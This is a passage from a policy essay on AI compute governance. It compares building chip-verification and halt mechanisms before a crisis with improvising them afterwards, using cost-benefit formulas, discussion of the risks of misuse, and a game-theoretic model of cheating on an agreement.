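Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost any amount on preparation. The only drawback that worries them is harm to innovation. They would consider a measure worth the money even if it had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, because so much is at stake.

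They recommend modest measures, including reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call in during an emergency. They say one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

None of these measures is a device on a chip, so the essay supports verification hardware only by extension. Public funding for a design would easily pass the essay's test, but a law requiring companies to install the devices might not if the devices slowed chips down or exposed trade secrets.

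Winter and Bullock also treat money as the main thing governments would spend. In verification, people are scarcer than money, and a team of 30 working on one secure enclosure would be a large share of the field.

### Being able to halt

MIRI's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. MIRI thinks a halt will eventually be necessary, but argues that even people who disagree should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a narrower "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training runs above an agreed size.

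Preparing for a halt doesn't commit anyone to one. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy, yet they could support research that makes one possible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that governments would need largely the same equipment and institutions to slow or steer AI development as to stop it.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, mainly worries that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

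| Reversibility | Number of ways | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed; someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Owners find ways to defeat chip monitoring; states refuse international verification |

Releasing a model is hard to reverse because running one takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but can then run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Even if a developer deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it couldn't prove to a rival that it had done so.

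There would also be no clear warning. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends acting early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly calls for a halt agreement to be ready as soon as governments are willing to adopt it.

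The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that tracking chips is somewhat more urgent than perfecting the devices that monitor them. Governments can't easily recover chips that have disappeared into hidden buildings, but they could replace a monitoring device that owners had learned to defeat. Barnett still wants governments to fund monitoring research now, because without trusted devices the last resort is to switch the chips off.

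### Why some would wait

The main argument for waiting comes from an online essay, published in September 2026, that imagines a US president calling an emergency meeting about superintelligence. According to the essay, the response would resemble the Cuban missile crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions over thirteen days, more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate. Officials would have only two to four weeks to reach a first deal, and no time to learn to trust an unfamiliar device.

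The author expects that after that deal there will be far more money, and that the field could grow a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The author's model for this is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. If 100 people work for two years before the crisis, they do 200 person-years of work, which 10,000 people could match in about a week.

The essay therefore advises today's specialists to put off elaborate chip mechanisms, cryptographic proofs of training and systems for mutual verification. They should first prepare what a government could use immediately:

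- inspection procedures
- records of where chips have gone
- satellite and heat monitoring
- attestation that uses functions already in chips

The author also wants someone to draft the memo for the president's meeting. It would cover how large the American lead is, what China might accept and what to do if talks fail.

One reader replied with an even simpler check: an inspector could look at the racks to confirm that no fast network cables run between them. This would rule out a large training run without revealing any secrets. The owner could still use the chips for research on better algorithms, which would gradually weaken the limit, but the delay would give engineers time to develop better checks.

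### Can a crisis budget make up the time?

The comparison in person-years leaves out the order the work has to happen in. Ten thousand recruits could do the research much faster, but they would still have to wait for factories, physical tests and a rival's inspection of the equipment. Operation Warp Speed itself relied on years of earlier research into messenger-RNA vaccines.

The essay also acknowledges that officials might use more advanced tools if national security agencies already knew and used them. If so, an early pilot could lead officials to trust tools they otherwise wouldn't. A working prototype would also give thousands of new recruits something to attack and improve. If the field had only papers, they would have to spend the first weeks deciding what to build.

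Another hope in the essay is that AI systems will do much of the emergency engineering, and they may well speed it up. But a president who called the meeting for fear of losing control of AI would have reason to be careful about letting the most advanced systems design the checks.

Short deadlines also weaken the case for elaborate hardware. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many preparations might not be ready by then. A mechanism that needs six years to reach most chips would probably arrive too late for a crisis in that period. However, the same report advises against waiting for experts to agree, because they may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. Half-finished work can still shorten the wait for verification once a crisis begins, provided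 the agreement lasts long enough for engineers to complete it.

Gan's model of a pause gives some idea of the value of better equipment. In the example where cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months, halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows how a crude and expensive system could prevent the agreement that was supposed to allow time to develop a better one.

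### The dispute as a calculation

A government deciding whether to build a particular tool early can compare the cost now with the expected saving later. Building early pays if

*p* · *s* · (*m* · *D* + *K*₁) > *K*₀

The table explains each quantity and gives two invented sets of numbers, one for a government that expects to gain from building early and one for a government inclined to wait.

| Quantity | Meaning | Inclined to build | Inclined to wait |
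|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that governments will need the tool | 20% | 20% |
| *s* | Chance that the early design will still fit | 50% | 30% |
| *m* | Months saved by starting early | 12 | 1 |
| *D* | Loss for each month without the tool | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| *K*₁ | Later cost avoided | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| *p* · *s* · (*m* · *D* + *K*₁) | Expected saving | $2.45 billion | $0.15 billion |
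| *K*₀ | Cost of building now | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The monthly loss might come from switching off a million chips because nobody can verify what they are doing. If each chip would have rented for $2.75 an hour, the owners lose about $2 billion a month. Building early returns almost five times its cost under the first set of numbers and less than a third of its cost under the second.

Most of the difference comes from *m*, the number of months an early start saves. If the government inclined to wait believed that number was 12, its expected saving would rise to $1.47 billion, and it should build. If it changed only its estimate of *s*, to 50 per cent, the saving would be $0.25 billion, and it should still wait. With the other numbers fixed, building early breaks even if it saves 2.25 months for the government inclined to build and about 3.9 months for the other.

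The real disagreement is much the same. There is little dispute about *p*, since the scramble essay also says a crisis could come soon, or about whether the stakes are high. If *D* includes a risk of human extinction, it is so large that saving even one month would justify almost any budget. But if a crisis programme starting from nothing could build the tool just as quickly, *m* is zero and the size of *D* doesn't matter. People who agree that AI might cause human extinction can therefore still disagree about whether to build a network tap this year.

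The essay probably underestimates *m* for equipment that a factory has to make or a rival has to inspect. Its case is stronger for cryptographic proofs of training, where most of the remaining work is mathematics and software that a large team could take up quickly. For sales records, *m* may be unlimited, because no amount of later spending can recover records that nobody kept. The essay also supports keeping those records now.

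The authors also disagree about *s*, but they divide differently. If technology is as hard to predict as Winter and Bullock say, a device designed for today's chips and training methods is less likely to suit later ones. Their argument therefore favours general tools over specialised ones. Barnett's point that slowing, steering and halting AI need much the same infrastructure raises *s*, because the equipment could be useful whichever policy governments choose.

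The result also depends on which stage of the work the calculation covers. Suppose a complete design costs $100 million and has the same expected saving of $150 million. Even the government inclined to wait should then pay for the design, though it should put off installing the device in millions of chips. But a design alone would save less than a finished system. The calculation should also count what else the specialists could have done with their time, which is the essay's main complaint about current research.

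### Standards fixed too soon

A government that builds early may settle on the wrong standard. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law that regulated home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

Their closest AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to change the $100 million threshold. A limit written into a chip's circuits could be even harder to change.

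Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency set and update such definitions, and writing rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. FlexHEG's signed updates would similarly allow changes to limits set in software. A government can also fund and publish several competing designs without requiring any of them. If the technology then changes, the government loses some money, but companies haven't rebuilt their data centres around the wrong design.

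But software can't correct every early choice. If engineers assume that dangerous training always needs fast connections between thousands of chips, a new training method that doesn't need them could defeat the device, however often its owner updates the limit. This lowers *s* in the formula. If the government has already made the device compulsory, the cost of removing it adds to *K*₀.

Bad predictions are less of a problem for an improvised system, because its designers can see the chips and training methods they have to deal with. But lasting too long may be as much of a problem as it is for a system built early. Judging by earlier technology controls, emergency powers and voting rules can outlast the emergency by decades, so a hurried system would need to expire on a set date unless governments renew it.

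### Who could use the controls for something else

If verification equipment is built before it is needed, governments could also be tempted to use it for other purposes. Critics of *Plan A*, the proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI, compared its chip rules to a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares them to American rules on addictive medicines. Chip factories, customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as drug factories and pharmacies do.

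Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. The essay also points out that the US government introduced some similar rules in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers had to check who their customers were and have an outside laboratory test the chips, and hardly anyone complained about surveillance.

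The comparison with medicines works fairly well for registration and inspection. It works less well for the software that *Plan A* would eventually put in the chips, which would let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time. Drug regulation doesn't let a foreign government close a country's pharmacies. Letting either country act alone means that neither can block a halt the other thinks necessary, but also that either could shut down the other's chips to hurt it in an unrelated dispute. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but a country that was cheating could then refuse to turn off its own chips.

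Barnett's proposal has a similar problem. To keep owners from disabling location checks, it would make new chips work only if they can securely prove where they are. Whoever decides which proofs to accept could then stop the chips, much as the holder of the signing key could by refusing to renew their licences.

Controls might also spread to ordinary computers. Alexander says training a frontier model on consumer hardware would now take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, so *Plan A* exempts them. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, the options under the plan would include taxing it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. One reader with a powerful home server objected strongly to hardware that limits what its owner can do with it. But as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous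 model, governments have to either control smaller machines or accept that the controls no longer work.

Alexander concedes that *Plan A* has some real costs. It would ban training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and require companies to publish their algorithms so that power doesn't become too concentrated. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement. To people who find the plan too restrictive, Alexander replies that governments would begin with steps they could reverse and adopt the strict parts only once the danger was clearer.

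Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to prevent abuse, which in the United States means oversight by Congress and the White House. This is a weak safeguard if the White House itself abuses the powers. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president is free to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which had often acted as the technology regulator. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, thought this would make it hard to build up an expert and independent staff.

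Bullock admits that governments might abuse new powers, so the longer essay doesn't recommend wider emergency powers. It cites the dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract.

IFP would likewise reject any measure that creates a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Most of the practical safeguards against misuse have to be in place before anyone needs the controls. Legislators can separate the agency that collects readings from the one that can order a shutdown, let courts review each order, and make the powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Engineers can divide the signing keys among several parties and leave out any remote off-switch that the agreement doesn't need.

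Improvised systems have no such keys, so nobody can remotely switch off large numbers of data centres, and a government can end the arrangement by sending the inspectors home. But inspectors may see much that a well-designed device would hide. The scramble essay predicts that governments will accept intrusive checks in the first months and rely mainly on executive action. An improvised system would therefore depend heavily on the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock chose not to expand. Those powers and the inspectors' access probably make it more open to abuses other than remote control.

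### A brake that encourages speed

Building a way to stop could also make people feel safer about racing. A company might argue that it can keep automating AI research because governments will be able to halt it later. Governments might put off a decision as long as the tools seemed nearly ready.

This could also make the formula misleading. If a ready-made brake encourages companies to go faster, governments become more likely to need it. That raises *p* and makes building early look more worthwhile, even though the world has become more dangerous. The extra danger belongs on the cost side, with *K*₀.

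Supporters can reply that the race is already happening, so the lack of a brake has done little to slow it. There is also no direct evidence yet that verification research makes companies less careful. But even with a working device, someone would still have to decide when to use it. One reader of Bullock's article saw this as the harder problem, and Barnett expects no clear signal before the point of no return. One reader of the scramble essay argued that pausing now would be simpler and more robust than agreeing to stop later at the right moment. Pausing now would avoid the timing problem, but governments would have to start with the tools they already have.

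A system that deters cheating may still fail to catch most attempts in time. In Gan's example, a country that keeps the agreement receives a payoff of 2.5 in arbitrary units. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country catches it in time. If the chance of catching it in time is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement. This monitoring is just strong enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

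Reducing that chance to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take nearly eight times as much monitoring and cost about four and a half times the most that either country in the example would be willing to pay. Designers should therefore publish the chance of catching a cheat, because a government told only that the system "deters cheating" could easily assume it is much higher.

A plan to improvise can create false assurance too. A company can claim that thousands of specialists would arrive in a crisis, and nobody can test that claim in advance. Engineers can at least test a prototype, and if it fails, governments will know that they don't yet have a working verification system.
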